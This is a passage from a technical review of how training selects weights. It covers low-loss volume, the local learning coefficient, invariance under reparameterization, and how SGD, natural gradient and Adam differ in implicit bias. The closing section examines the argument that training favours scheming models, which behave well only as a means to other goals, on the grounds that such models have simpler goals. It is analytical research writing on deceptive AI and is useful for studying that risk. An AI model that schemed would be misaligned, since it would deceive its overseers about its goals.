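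Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, confirmed that poisoned networks usually have smaller volumes, often even when mislabeled examples make up only 3% of the training set. But they found that adding correctly labeled examples also shrinks the volume. They trained networks on different amounts of data and measured each one's low-loss region on the same small dataset. On 60 MNIST images, networks trained on just those images had much larger volumes than networks trained on all 60,000, but reached only 67.5% test accuracy, compared with 97.7% for the others.

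The result supports the claim that training finds large regions, since training on 60 images never finds the small region that generalizes better, but it contradicts the claim that larger regions generalize better. In both kinds of experiment, the smaller region belonged to the network that had learned to fit additional labels, whether correct or incorrect. Local volume may therefore indicate how much a network has learned beyond the data used to measure the volume, but not whether what it learned is correct.

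For image classifiers, Fan and colleagues found that volume falls as a power law in the number of training examples, D. The largest distance to the edge of the region is proportional to D^α, where α is −0.18 for a standard network on MNIST and −0.34 on CIFAR-10. Ten times as much data reduces the distance on MNIST by about a third. Because the volume grows as this distance raised to the power of the number of weights, even a modest reduction in distance makes the volume vastly smaller.

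The pattern did not always hold on other tasks. In separating points on interleaved spirals and in arithmetic modulo 97, networks trained on enough data sometimes ended up in smaller regions than networks trained on even more data. In the arithmetic task, continuing training from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data hardly changed the training loss, but test accuracy rose sharply and the volume shrank.

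Fan and colleagues suggest that training may still favor volume in these cases if there are many small regions whose combined volume is large. Their measurements can't be used to test this, because each covers only the neighborhood of one network. The measurements also have the problems of sampling random directions, although the differences between image classifiers appear much larger than the measurement error. For the spirals and the arithmetic task, the differences were about as large as the variation between random seeds.

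## The learning coefficient, an invariant of how volume shrinks

As the loss tolerance falls, the volume of low-loss weights around a minimum shrinks at a rate that does not depend on the coordinates or the choice of measure, although the volume itself does. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) uses this rate to measure the complexity of a single trained network. It builds on singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions.

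### The volume law

Take a minimum w* of the population loss, which is the average loss over the whole data distribution. Draw a small ball around w* in which no point has a lower loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of the points in the ball whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, the positive integer m is its multiplicity, and c is a constant. When m is 1, halving a small tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so specifying the low-loss region takes λ more bits. A low λ means the region shrinks slowly.

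Lau and colleagues illustrate the law with two losses. For w₁² + w₂², the low-loss region is a disk of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1.

The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero along both axes, and the low-loss region is a cross. Within the square from −1 to 1, a point belongs to it if |w₁| < √ε/w₂². A quarter of its area is

∫₀¹ min(1, √ε/w₂²) dw₂ = 2ε^(1/4) − ε^(1/2)

The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the cross has area about 0.08, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁸ for the disk. The same calculation for w₁²w₂² gives √ε·(1 + ½ log(1/ε)) for a quarter of the area, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The logarithm appears because both axes contribute equally.

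For more complicated losses, the general method is to find new variables u in which the loss is a product of powers u_j^(2k_j) and the volume factor is a product of powers u_j^(h_j), apart from factors that stay positive. The learning coefficient is then

λ = min over j of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j)

The loss w₁²w₂⁴ needs no change of variables, and λ is the smaller of 1/2 and 1/4, which is 1/4. For w₁² + w₂², the substitution w₁ = u, w₂ = uv gives u²(1 + v²) with volume factor |u|, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Hironaka's 1964 theorem guarantees that such variables exist for analytic losses. The formula then shows why λ is always rational.

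In a regular model, different parameters always give different predictions, and the Fisher matrix is positive definite. The loss therefore curves upward in all d directions around each minimum. The low-loss region is approximately an ellipsoid with d radii, each proportional to √ε, so V(ε) is proportional to ε^(d/2), and the curvatures affect only the constant factor c. Every minimum of a regular model therefore has λ = d/2, half the parameter count, so λ cannot be used to rank them.

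Neural networks are not regular, and their λ can be much lower than that of a regular model with the same number of parameters. A direction in which the loss is constant adds nothing to λ, and one in which the loss rises like w⁴ or w⁶ adds 1/4 or 1/6, instead of the 1/2 added when it rises like w². The Hessian is zero along the constant, w⁴ and w⁶ directions, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

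### Why a change of coordinates leaves λ alone

Lau and colleagues prove the invariance with the change-of-variables formula:

1. Let φ be a smooth map with a smooth inverse that takes the old weights to new coordinates. Each network keeps its loss.
2. The low-loss volume in the new coordinates is Ṽ(ε) = ∫ |det J| dw, where J is the matrix of first derivatives of φ and the integral covers the old low-loss region.
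3. Near the minimum, |det J| stays between two positive constants c₁ and c₂.
4. Therefore c₁V(ε) ≤ Ṽ(ε) ≤ c₂V(ε). If the two volumes had different values of λ or m, their ratio would go to zero or infinity as ε shrinks, which these bounds forbid.

For example, the coordinate u = a³ enlarges areas at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) by very different factors, but these factors change only c. The argument also covers a change of measure, because any smooth probability density that is positive at the minimum is bounded in the same way. So λ, unlike local volume, does not depend on the initialization distribution.

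The learning coefficient's invariance also requires the change of parameters to have a smooth inverse. The map u = w³ is smooth, but its inverse is not smooth at zero. It turns the loss w² into |u|^(2/3) and changes the volume exponent at zero from 1/2 to 3/2.

In the network b·ReLU(a·x), the curvature across the curve of perfect fits is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Within a small distance r of either point, the region with loss below ε is a strip of length 2r and width 2√(2ε/h), where h is the curvature. Its area is about 4r·√ε at (1, 1) and 0.57r·√ε at (10, 0.1). The constants differ by a factor of 7, but both areas are proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2 at both points. It is also 1/2 if the correct slope is 3 instead of 1, so in this network λ does not distinguish between positive slopes.

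Any smooth symmetry preserves λ for the same reason, including rescaling and the invertible matrices of attention. But weights that compute the same function without being related by a symmetry can have different values. Consider a linear network that multiplies its input by a and then by b₁, b₂ and b₃ to produce three outputs. If the correct outputs are all zero, the loss at input 1 is

½a²(b₁² + b₂² + b₃²)

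Two settings that both compute the zero function can have different λ. At a = 0 with all the b's equal to 1, only a has to stay small, so λ = 1/2. At a = 1 with all the b's equal to 0, the three b's have to stay small, so λ = 3/2. The function can be given a single value, the lowest λ among all the settings that compute it, which here is 1/2. Watanabe's original, global learning coefficient is the lowest λ among all the best-fitting settings.

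### The role of λ in Bayesian learning

Bayesian learning gives each weight setting a probability proportional to its prior density times e^(−nL_n(w)), where L_n is the average loss on n training examples. Settings whose loss is more than about 1/n above the minimum receive little probability. The total for the neighborhood of a minimum w* is therefore roughly e^(−nL_n(w*))·V(1/n), which is proportional to e^(−nL_n(w*))·n^(−λ) when m = 1. The negative logarithm of this total is the free energy. Watanabe's formula, in the local form that Lau and colleagues give, is

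F_n = nL_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + terms that stay bounded

A region with a lower free energy has a higher probability. If two solutions fit equally well, the one with the lower λ eventually dominates, a principle that *Patterning* (2026) calls internal model selection. If one fits better, the preference depends on the amount of data. Suppose one solution has λ = 10 and another has λ = 50 but a loss that is 0.01 lower. If we ignore the constants, Bayesian learning favors the first until 0.01n exceeds 40 log n, which happens at about 43,000 examples.

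Watanabe also proved that, in this setting, the expected excess loss of Bayesian predictions on new data is about λ/n, as Furman and Lau (2024) explain in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*. In a regular model this is the classical d/(2n).

These theorems concern Bayesian learning. Lau and colleagues suspect that λ also influences what SGD finds, but they have no proof. The free-energy formula also assumes that all the best-fitting weights near the minimum make the same predictions, and it requires a condition on how much the losses vary between examples. Both conditions hold if the network can match the true distribution exactly, but Lau and colleagues say it is unclear whether the conditions are reasonable for real data.

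### What the invariance costs

The learning coefficient λ depends on the data. If a linear model has two weights and its two inputs vary independently, λ = 1. If the second input is always zero in the data, its weight doesn't affect the loss, and λ = 1/2 even at the same weights. Reporting λ therefore requires specifying the data distribution, but not a metric.

It also depends on how the architecture represents functions. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight w between 0 and 1:

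f(x) = w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x)

Here f₁ is a simple function, such as the identity, and f₂ is a random lookup table. If f₂ is correct, the squared error near w = 0 grows like w¹⁶, so λ = 1/16. If f₁ is correct, the squared error near w = 1 grows like (1 − w)², so λ = 1/2. By this measure, the lookup table is the simpler solution. Lau and colleagues call the example contrived and conjecture that λ might track a more general kind of complexity in neural networks.

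The third drawback is that λ describes how volume shrinks only in the limit as the tolerance approaches zero. Suppose the loss is w⁴ + 10⁻⁶w². The second term dominates only when |w| is below 0.001, where the loss is below about 2×10⁻¹². The true λ is 1/2, but at any larger tolerance the volume shrinks as if λ were 1/4. Since the relevant tolerance for a Bayesian learner is about 1/n, the learner would need around a trillion examples before the true λ described its behavior.

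λ leaves out the constant c, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. The argument for ignoring c is that, as the tolerance shrinks, any difference in the exponent eventually outweighs any difference in the constant. For example, a set of solutions with an extra free dimension eventually takes up more volume than one without it. Some singular-learning researchers accept that real tolerances are finite, but expect that only an enormous constant could change which set has more volume.

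Scherlis and Belrose prefer to measure the volume itself, over the full range of tolerances, because they want to compare networks that have little in common. Another reason to measure the volume is that the exponent's effect on the free energy grows only with log n, which is about 14 for a million examples. In a network with a million curved directions, making the low-loss region 1% wider in each direction multiplies its volume by 1.01^1,000,000, or about e^9,950. With a million examples, this has the same effect on the free energy as lowering λ by 720. Although 720 is small compared with a λ of 500,000, the constant can determine which of two large networks has the lower free energy when their values of λ are close.

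The eigenvalues of a trained network's Hessian also tend to fall off gradually, without a clear gap between flat and curved directions, so the effective number of constrained directions depends on the tolerance. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a critique of how researchers apply the theory, argues that this makes the limit irrelevant to realistic networks. It accepts Watanabe's theorems but points out that they hold the number of weights fixed while the data grow without bound. In the worst case, the amount of data needed is exponential in the number of weights.

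The critique's main example is factoring a matrix into two smaller ones. The singular values of weight matrices in real networks roughly follow a power law, so many are small but few are exactly zero. According to the critique, which omits the full calculation, treating the small ones as zero gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy, whatever the cutoff. Its other example is a network that learns modular addition, where the free energy depends mainly on the number of neurons and not on the geometry around any one singular point.

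A reply to the post *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* disagrees and puts the start of the asymptotic regime at about 200 examples. It doesn't say which models this figure comes from, and the figure could hold for small models but not for networks with millions of weights. The matrix example is more relevant to large networks, but it needs a published derivation.

Restoring the constant would also bring back the dependence on a measure. In Bayesian learning the prior supplies that measure, but for SGD the choice requires a justification.

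### Whether the estimator is invariant too

Exact values of λ are known for few networks, so Lau and colleagues estimate it by sampling. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, the amount of weight space with excess loss near ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). Weighting each setting by e^(−nβε) then gives an average excess loss of λ/(nβ). This suggests the estimator

λ̂ = nβ·(average of L_n(w) over the samples − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n

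To keep the samples near w*, Lau and colleagues draw them from a distribution proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

The second term pulls the weights back toward w* with strength γ. The sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), repeats the update

w ← w + (η/2)·(−nβ∇L(w) + γ(w* − w)) + √η·noise

where L is the loss on a random batch and the noise has the same variance for every weight. Both the pull and the noise are Euclidean, so invariance of λ does not guarantee invariance of λ̂.

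The effect of the pull can be calculated when the loss is approximately quadratic with curvatures hᵢ:

λ̂ ≈ ½ Σᵢ hᵢ/(hᵢ + γ/(nβ))

This is half the soft rank that Shoham and colleagues propose, with γ/(nβ) in place of the weight decay, and changes under rescaling. In the two-weight network with n = 1,000 and γ = 100, the estimate is about 0.37 at (1, 1) and 0.50 at (10, 0.1). With more data or a weaker pull, both estimates approach the correct value of 1/2. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the pull does no harm under suitable conditions on γ, but have not proved it.

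The noise would not matter if the sampler could take an unlimited number of infinitesimal steps. In practice, the sampler becomes unstable unless the step size η is below about 4/(nβh), where h is the largest curvature. This limit is fifty times smaller at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), so flat directions take correspondingly longer to explore.

Lau and colleagues test rescaling in an appendix, and Furman and Lau report the same kind of test. They rescale two adjacent layers of a small ReLU network, varying the factor over eight orders of magnitude, and the estimated learning coefficient stays constant up to sampling error. But the plain sampler would need prohibitively small steps, so they add a preconditioner that gives each layer its own step size, set by hand from the known rescaling factor. This largely undoes the rescaling before the sampler runs. The test therefore shows that a corrected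 estimator can be invariant, but not whether the plain one is. For an ordinary trained network, nobody knows the right factors in advance.

### Accuracy and experiments

Deep linear networks, which multiply matrices without an activation function, are the main test of how accurately the learning coefficient can be estimated, because Aoyagi derived its exact values for these networks in 2024. Lau and colleagues found that their estimates closely matched the exact values for networks with up to 100 million weights. However, they compared the estimate at a randomly chosen perfect fit with the lowest λ among all perfect fits, which can be lower than λ at the chosen one.

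In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) removed this ambiguity by constructing perfect fits whose own λ they could calculate. They compared five samplers. Plain SGLD's estimates were accurate at typical points but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. In networks with 10 million weights, a significant share of its runs diverged at the step sizes that gave the right average. A version that uses RMSProp to adapt the step size for each weight worked best overall, although its estimates were too high at typical points.

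RMSProp divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, which should also reduce the dependence on rescaling but does not remove it. If rescaling multiplies a weight by c, its gradient is divided by c, and RMSProp makes the weight's effective learning rate c times larger. Full compensation would require a factor of c².

No theorem yet explains why these samplers work. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the usual convergence proofs assume limits on how fast the gradient grows, which deep linear networks violate. Watanabe's theorem doesn't cover the method either, because it requires a bounded region and the method uses a Gaussian pull instead. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) notes that researchers often use a different β because the sampler behaves better. The estimate then describes how volume changes at a different finite tolerance.

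Lau and colleagues also tracked λ̂ while training ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with five random seeds per setting. They varied the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.2, the batch size from 16 to 1,024, and the momentum (the fraction of each step carried over to the next) from 0 to 0.9. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum all led to lower λ̂ and higher test accuracy, even though most runs reached a training loss near zero.

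The true values are unknown here, so only comparisons between runs are informative, and differences in weight scale could affect those. ResNet18 uses batch normalization, so lengthening many of its weight vectors lowers the curvature without changing the function. Each gradient step is perpendicular to such a vector, so it lengthens the vector, and larger steps lengthen it more. A sampler with a fixed Euclidean pull and step size would give a lower λ̂ for the longer vectors. This could explain part of the learning rate's effect, but not why stronger weight decay, which shortens the vectors, also lowered the estimate.

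In another experiment, networks with 1.9 million weights trained on MNIST had a λ̂ of about 1,000, compared with a maximum of about 930,000 for a regular model of that size. The pull may account for some of this gap. With γ = 100 and 60,000 examples, γ/(nβ) is about 0.018, so by the formula for the quadratic case, any direction with curvature below that counts for less than half its full value. The estimate of 1,000 is thus better read as a count of directions whose curvature exceeds a chosen threshold than as the limiting exponent.

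Exact values of λ are not known for language models, so estimates cannot be checked against them. Hitchcock and Hoogland estimated λ for single attention heads of a four-layer transformer during training. The RMSProp version of SGLD gave consistent curves, but plain SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp version failed visibly, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong numbers.

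Exact methods still cover only small or special models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds, in a bounded number of steps, the local exponent of any polynomial in two variables. For networks with one hidden layer, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds on this exponent at singular points of the set of perfect fits, where an earlier formula did not apply.

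## How the training algorithm singles out one set of coordinates

Rescaled copies of a network compute the same function, but gradient descent can update them differently because it takes derivatives with respect to particular parameters and then adjusts those parameters. A measure that depends on the same coordinates may therefore describe which solutions training tends to reach, even if it is not a property of the function. This is the main reply to the objection that flatness and norm are not invariant.

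In the two-weight network b·ReLU(a·x), the choice of coordinates can determine where training ends. Suppose training starts at (a, b) = (0.1, 0.001) and takes very small steps. If the algorithm adjusts a and b, it ends close to (1, 1). If it adjusts w = ab and s = ½ ln(a/b) instead, it ends at (10, 0.1). Both runs start from the same network, use the same loss and reach the same function, but the final sharpness in (a, b) is 2 in the first run and 100 in the second.

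In the second run, the loss ½(w − 1)² does not depend on s, so s never changes and the ratio a/b stays at 100. The first run follows a different conservation law.

### What small steps conserve

As the steps shrink, gradient descent approaches gradient flow, in which the weights move continuously against the gradient. Let r = ab − 1 be the error on the training example. For positive a,

da/dt = −r·b and db/dt = −r·a

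The rates of change of a² and b² are 2a·da/dt and 2b·db/dt. Both equal −2rab, so the difference a² − b² stays constant throughout training.

This fixes the end point. At a perfect fit ab = 1, so

a² + b² = √((a² − b²)² + 4)

The left side is both the squared norm and the largest Hessian eigenvalue. Its final value depends only on the initial imbalance a² − b². If both weights start positive and small, the imbalance is close to zero and training ends near (1, 1), the copy that is flattest and has the lowest norm. Training that starts at (10, 0.05) ends near (10, 0.1).

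Gradient flow conserves the difference between the squared norms of each ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Zhao and colleagues, in their survey of symmetry, credit this result to Du and colleagues. For weights that feed into batch normalization, gradient flow conserves the length of the incoming weights alone. It is unclear whether symmetries account for all the conserved quantities in most architectures.

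So far the coordinates have selected only among copies of one function. They can also select among functions. Take a network with two inputs and slopes w₁ = a₁b₁ and w₂ = a₂b₂, and train it on the single example x = (2, 1) with correct output 1. Any slopes with 2w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit. Gradient flow gives these results:

| Adjusted numbers | Starting values | Final w₁ | Final w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slopes themselves | both 0.0001 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
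| The four weights | all 0.01 | 0.496 | 0.007 |
| The four weights | all 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The first two runs start from the same function. Adjusting the weights instead of the slopes produces a network that almost ignores the second input, because each slope then grows at a rate proportional to its current size. The third run shows that getting a sparse solution also depends on starting with small weights.

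### The limit on the step size

Real training takes finite steps, so it cannot settle at a minimum that is too sharp for its step size. Along a direction with curvature h, each gradient step of size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh. If h exceeds 2/η, the distance grows. Gradient descent can therefore settle at (1, 1) with any step size below 1, but to settle at (10, 0.1) it needs a step size below about 0.02.

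A slightly larger step size pushes the weights along the valley of perfect fits. With η = 0.025 and a start at (10, 0.11), the slope overshoots by more and more, and the loss climbs to about 135. After some 20 steps, the weights settle near (7.2, 0.14), where the sharpness is about 51, below the limit of 80. They move toward balance because each step multiplies a² − b² by exactly

1 − η²r²

This factor is close to 1 when errors are small, but large errors shrink the imbalance quickly. A much larger step size would make training diverge.

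At the largest step size that still permits convergence, training can converge only to the flattest minima. Mulayoff and Michaeli describe these minima for deep linear networks in *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks*, assuming uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. Suppose an m-layer network amplifies one input by a factor σ, more than any other input. At a flattest minimum, the first k layers together amplify that input by σ^(k/m), and they amplify no input by more than √m times as much. With four layers and σ = 16, the total amplification of that input after each layer is 2, 4, 8 and 16. At other minima, one layer could amplify the input a thousandfold and the next could undo it.

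These results support the reply only in part. All the minima in that setting compute the same function, so flatness distinguishes between implementations of it and has no bearing on generalization. The limit also rules out unstable minima without determining which stable one training reaches. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work that sharpness often rises during training until it reaches the limit. The final sharpness may therefore reflect the step size more than the network.

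### Weight decay along the orbit

Adding the penalty (μ/2)(a² + b²) to the loss adds −μa to da/dt and −μb to db/dt. The error terms still cancel, which leaves

d(a² − b²)/dt = −2μ(a² − b²)

The imbalance now decays exponentially. With μ = 0.01, it falls from 99.99 at (10, 0.1) to 1 in about 230 units of time, or 23,000 steps of size 0.01. The weights end at a = b ≈ 0.995, with a slope of 0.99. Weight decay therefore moves the network along its orbit to the balanced point and changes the function slightly.

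At a minimum of the penalized loss, the raw norm is already the smallest on the orbit, so someone who trains to convergence with this penalty can use the raw norm as the invariant value. If the decay is weak or the run is short, the raw norm and the invariant value can still differ greatly.

### Moving the weights during training

Teleportation tests directly whether position on an orbit matters. It pauses training, applies a symmetry to the weights and then resumes training. The jump leaves the loss unchanged but can change the gradient. In the two-weight network, the gradient has length |r|·√(a² + b²). For a slope of 0.2, the length is 1.60 at (2, 0.1) and 0.51 at the balanced point.

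Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries*, chose the teleportation that makes the gradient as large as possible. Under standard guarantees, SGD eventually visits a point where the gradient is small. They prove that if SGD teleports this way before every step, the gradient becomes small on that point's entire orbit. Their theorem assumes that a largest gradient exists on the orbit. This assumption fails in the two-weight network, where more extreme rescaling always gives a larger gradient.

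In their experiments, a single teleportation during the first pass through MNIST sped up training with momentum, AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam. On CIFAR-10, they used teleportation to change the sharpness after 20 passes. Teleporting to a flatter point lowered the validation loss only slightly, and teleporting to a sharper one had no effect. This is weak support for the idea that flatness causes lower validation loss, especially since sharpness correlated with validation loss at 0.90 across 100 separately trained networks. The test is also imperfect because their transformations preserve the loss only on the batch used to compute them, so each teleportation slightly changes the loss on other data.

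Other methods move the weights the opposite way, toward the smallest norm on the orbit. According to the survey by Zhao and colleagues, this also improves training speed and test accuracy. The survey also describes algorithms that don't depend on rescaling, such as Path-SGD, which measures the size of each step by the change in the products of weights along paths. The argument that raw sharpness matters because the optimizer responds to it therefore doesn't apply to networks trained with Path-SGD.

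### Noise in stochastic gradient descent

Noise in SGD's gradient estimates also moves the weights along their orbit. Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations*, analyze a model whose slope is a product of two weights. Each step multiplies the imbalance by 1 − η²g², where g is the derivative of the batch's loss with respect to the slope. With full-batch training, g goes to zero at a perfect fit and the imbalance stops changing. With noisy batches, g keeps fluctuating, so the imbalance shrinks toward zero if the steps are small enough.

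The effect can be very slow. Suppose the labels in the two-weight network are randomly 0.9 or 1.1, so that g is ±0.1 at slope 1. With η = 0.01, each step reduces the imbalance by one part in a million. If the weights started at (10, 0.1) and the slope stayed at 1, the imbalance would take about 4.6 million steps to fall to 1.

*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) proves a more general "law of balance" for rescaling. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) extends the idea to other symmetries and shows that the noise singles out one equilibrium point on an orbit.

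That point need not be flat. Xu and colleagues start from the approximation that SGD minimizes

L(θ) + (η/4)·(average of ‖∇L_B(θ)‖² over batches B)

When the learning rate η is small, SGD selects the perfect fits with the least gradient noise. For deep linear networks with noisy labels, the selected fit can be calculated exactly. It is the flattest one if the label noise is equally strong in every output, but otherwise it can be arbitrarily sharp.

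For example, take a two-layer linear network that learns to copy two independent inputs of variance 1 to two outputs. By Xu and colleagues' formula, the trace of the Hessian is 8, its lowest possible value, when both outputs are equally noisy. It rises to about 19 if the noise in one output has ten times the standard deviation of the noise in the other, and to 146 if it has a hundred times. With the tenfold difference, the path to the less noisy output ends up with a squared outgoing weight of 7.1 and a squared incoming weight of 0.14. They also found that uneven label noise led to sharper solutions in nonlinear networks, including transformers.

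Other recent work does find a preference for flat minima. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, observed that SGD repeatedly escapes sharp valleys early in training before it settles in one basin. Stronger noise prolongs this phase and makes a flat final basin more likely. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) gives the usual explanation that the noise is stronger where the curvature is higher. The findings are compatible if noise usually rises with curvature but can fail to do so when labels are uneven.

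The derivation by Ahmed and colleagues does not establish their claim that SGD favors minima that are flat relative to the Fisher matrix, a preference that would be invariant under reparameterization. They acknowledge that, in their approximation, a basin's probability depends only on the ordinary Hessian, and that the Fisher matrix appears because they multiply and divide by its determinant. Their long-run distribution also requires equally strong noise in all directions that affect the loss, but they assume noise shaped by the Fisher matrix.

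### Other optimizers have other preferences

The reply so far has treated a and b as the natural coordinates. Kristiadi and colleagues show that the preference really comes from a metric. They write gradient flow in the general form

dθ/dt = −G⁻¹∇L

In ordinary gradient descent, G is the identity. If we change coordinates and convert G to match, we get the original path, exactly for gradient flow and approximately for finite steps. If we leave G as the identity, we are using a new metric and therefore a new algorithm. The two runs from (0.1, 0.001) differed because each used the Euclidean metric in its own coordinates.

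Changing the optimizer has the same kind of effect as changing the coordinates. Natural gradient descent uses the Fisher matrix as G, here with the pseudo-inverse in place of the inverse. An idealized Adam that divides each derivative by its current size alone keeps only the sign, so all weights move at the same speed. The table compares these methods on the two-weight network, starting from (0.1, 0.001).

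| Method | Constant for very small steps | End point | Step-size limit at (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on a and b | a² − b² | (1.00, 1.00) | 0.02 |
| Natural gradient on a and b | a² − b² | (1.00, 1.00) | 2 |
| Sign of the gradient on a and b | a − b | (1.05, 0.95) | always overshoots |
| Gradient descent on w and s | a/b | (10, 0.1) | 2 |

Natural gradient follows the same path as gradient descent here, but its step-size limit is 2 at every perfect fit, so large steps no longer favor balanced weights. In an experiment, Kristiadi and colleagues found that Adam reaches much sharper minima than SGD when they divide the Hessian by each optimizer's metric. Since the two sharpness values come from different metrics, this does not show that Adam finds more complex functions.

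Researchers can even design coordinates to produce a chosen preference. For the ordinary product w = uv, Aladrah and colleagues calculate that the balanced settings give each slope a weight of 1/|w|, which favors slopes near zero. They then replace the product by

w = ½v(3u² − v² + 3)

This formula can also produce any slope, but training favors slopes of +1 and −1. The formula performed as well as a tuned explicit penalty in a test that required recovering interactions of exactly ±1 in a model of a magnet. The calculation assumes that the imbalance changes much more slowly than the slope and that probability follows volume among the balanced settings. With the different noise that Portilheiro and colleagues study, the ordinary product does not favor small slopes when weight decay vanishes.

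### Why training need not sample by volume

Scherlis and Belrose think that what they call the strong volume hypothesis is probably false for real networks. Under this hypothesis, training picks low-loss weights in proportion to their prior probability, as Bayesian learning does, so one could try to avoid the details of the training algorithm by assuming it.

Their counterexample is a quadratic bowl. Without noise, gradient flow multiplies the spread of the starting points by e^(−ht) along a direction with curvature h. After 5 units of time, this factor is 0.007 for h = 1 but 0.95 for h = 0.01. Two points with the same loss can therefore have very different probabilities, depending on their direction from the minimum.

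Noise corrects this only if it is equally strong in all directions. Along a direction with curvature h and noise strength q, the long-run variance is q/(2h). If q is the same in every direction, points with equal loss become equally likely, as a Bayesian sampler requires. If q is proportional to h, the variance is the same in steep and flat directions, so points with equal loss are no longer equally likely.

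Scherlis and Belrose find a weaker version more plausible, in which the probability that training ends in a low-loss region is proportional to the prior probability of that region's basin, the set of starting points from which training reaches it. For noiseless gradient flow, this is true by definition. But the basin can be much larger than the low-loss region, so the local volume around a trained network does not determine how often training finds it. They also suggest that adaptive optimizers such as Adam partly undo the advantage that simple functions get from filling more weight space, which would explain why these optimizers often generalize worse than SGD.

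In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which the learning coefficient and a second exponent determine how easily SGD can reach different weights. In this model, the long-run distribution is a Bayesian one, corrected for how accessible each region is. They compared many small networks trained on a two-dimensional dataset with samples from an approximate Bayesian method. SGD concentrated on one cluster of solutions more than the Bayesian method did, and after the correction the two distributions nearly agreed. But the correction has an adjustable length scale, which they chose partly by using the observed SGD distribution, so the agreement is weaker evidence than an independent prediction would be.

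Their measurements also show that the distance a ResNet18's weights had moved barely grew with training time. It grew as t^0.004, so ten times more training would increase it by only about 1%. The low learning rate in the final phase probably contributed to this. The distance grew faster for three small language models, with exponents between 0.32 and 0.49. The theory does not yet cover Adam, and it assumes large batches and an approximate steady state.

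### What a claim about training must specify

"Training favors low M" is incomplete for any measure M until it names four things:

- **The architecture.** The same slope can come from one adjustable number or from a product of several, and gradient descent then selects different functions.
- **The coordinates and metric.** The claim must state which numbers the optimizer adjusts and how it measures the size of a step.
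- **The optimizer and its settings.** These include the step size, batch size, weight decay and length of training. For SGD, the noise in the data matters as well.
- **The initialization.** Its scale and imbalance can determine the end point, and without weight decay or noise their influence may never fade.

A complete claim about the two-weight network would be that gradient flow on a and b, started with both weights between 0 and 0.1, reaches a perfect fit with a squared norm between 2 and 2.00003. This is true even though the squared norm is not invariant, but it becomes false if the optimizer adjusts w and s instead of a and b. The claim describes only which weights training finds among those that compute the same function. A claim that training favors some functions over others requires a setting where several functions fit the data and a measure that distinguishes between them.

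## What the measures can support about which goals training favors

Some researchers worry that training favors schemers because schemers can have simpler goals. A model that behaves well only as a means to something else could have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one, while a model that wants what its designers intended needs a specific goal. As an argument about training, this has three premises:

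1. There is a well-defined measure of simplicity for trained networks.
2. Training favors networks that score as simpler on that measure.
3. Some schemer scores as simpler than every non-schemer that performs equally well in training.

The argument works only if the same measure appears in all three.

### What "simple" means in the argument

Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments*, a section of *Scheming AIs*, separates three meanings:

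- Re-writing simplicity is the length of the network's algorithm when written as an ordinary program. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who considers scheming likely, uses this meaning.
- Parameter simplicity is the number of weights that encode the algorithm.
- Trivial simplicity is a high prior probability and nothing more. In this sense, "the murderer is a man" is simpler than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog".

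Re-writing simplicity depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes program lengths by at most a constant, the length of a translator, so many discussions ignore the choice of language. Carlsmith is not sure it is safe to ignore here. If the translator takes 10,000 bits and the programs for two goals differ by 50 bits, the choice of language can determine which goal is simpler. Gradient descent also never operates on such a program, so any link to training would have to go through the weights.

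Trivial simplicity makes the argument circular. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that any probability distribution can be described as a preference for simplicity. If each outcome x with probability ν(x) gets a code of about log₂(1/ν(x)) bits, the most likely outcomes have the shortest codes. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) makes the same point about predictors. If "simple" just means "likely to come out of training", training favors simple networks by definition, and claiming that some schemer is simpler assumes the conclusion that training is more likely to produce it. Function probability avoids this circularity because it is defined over random weights before training, which leaves open whether training favors the probable functions.

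### Counting the weights a network uses

Carlsmith often focuses on parameter simplicity because training has a limited number of weights to work with. An algorithm that needs fewer weights leaves more for other purposes, which should raise reward.

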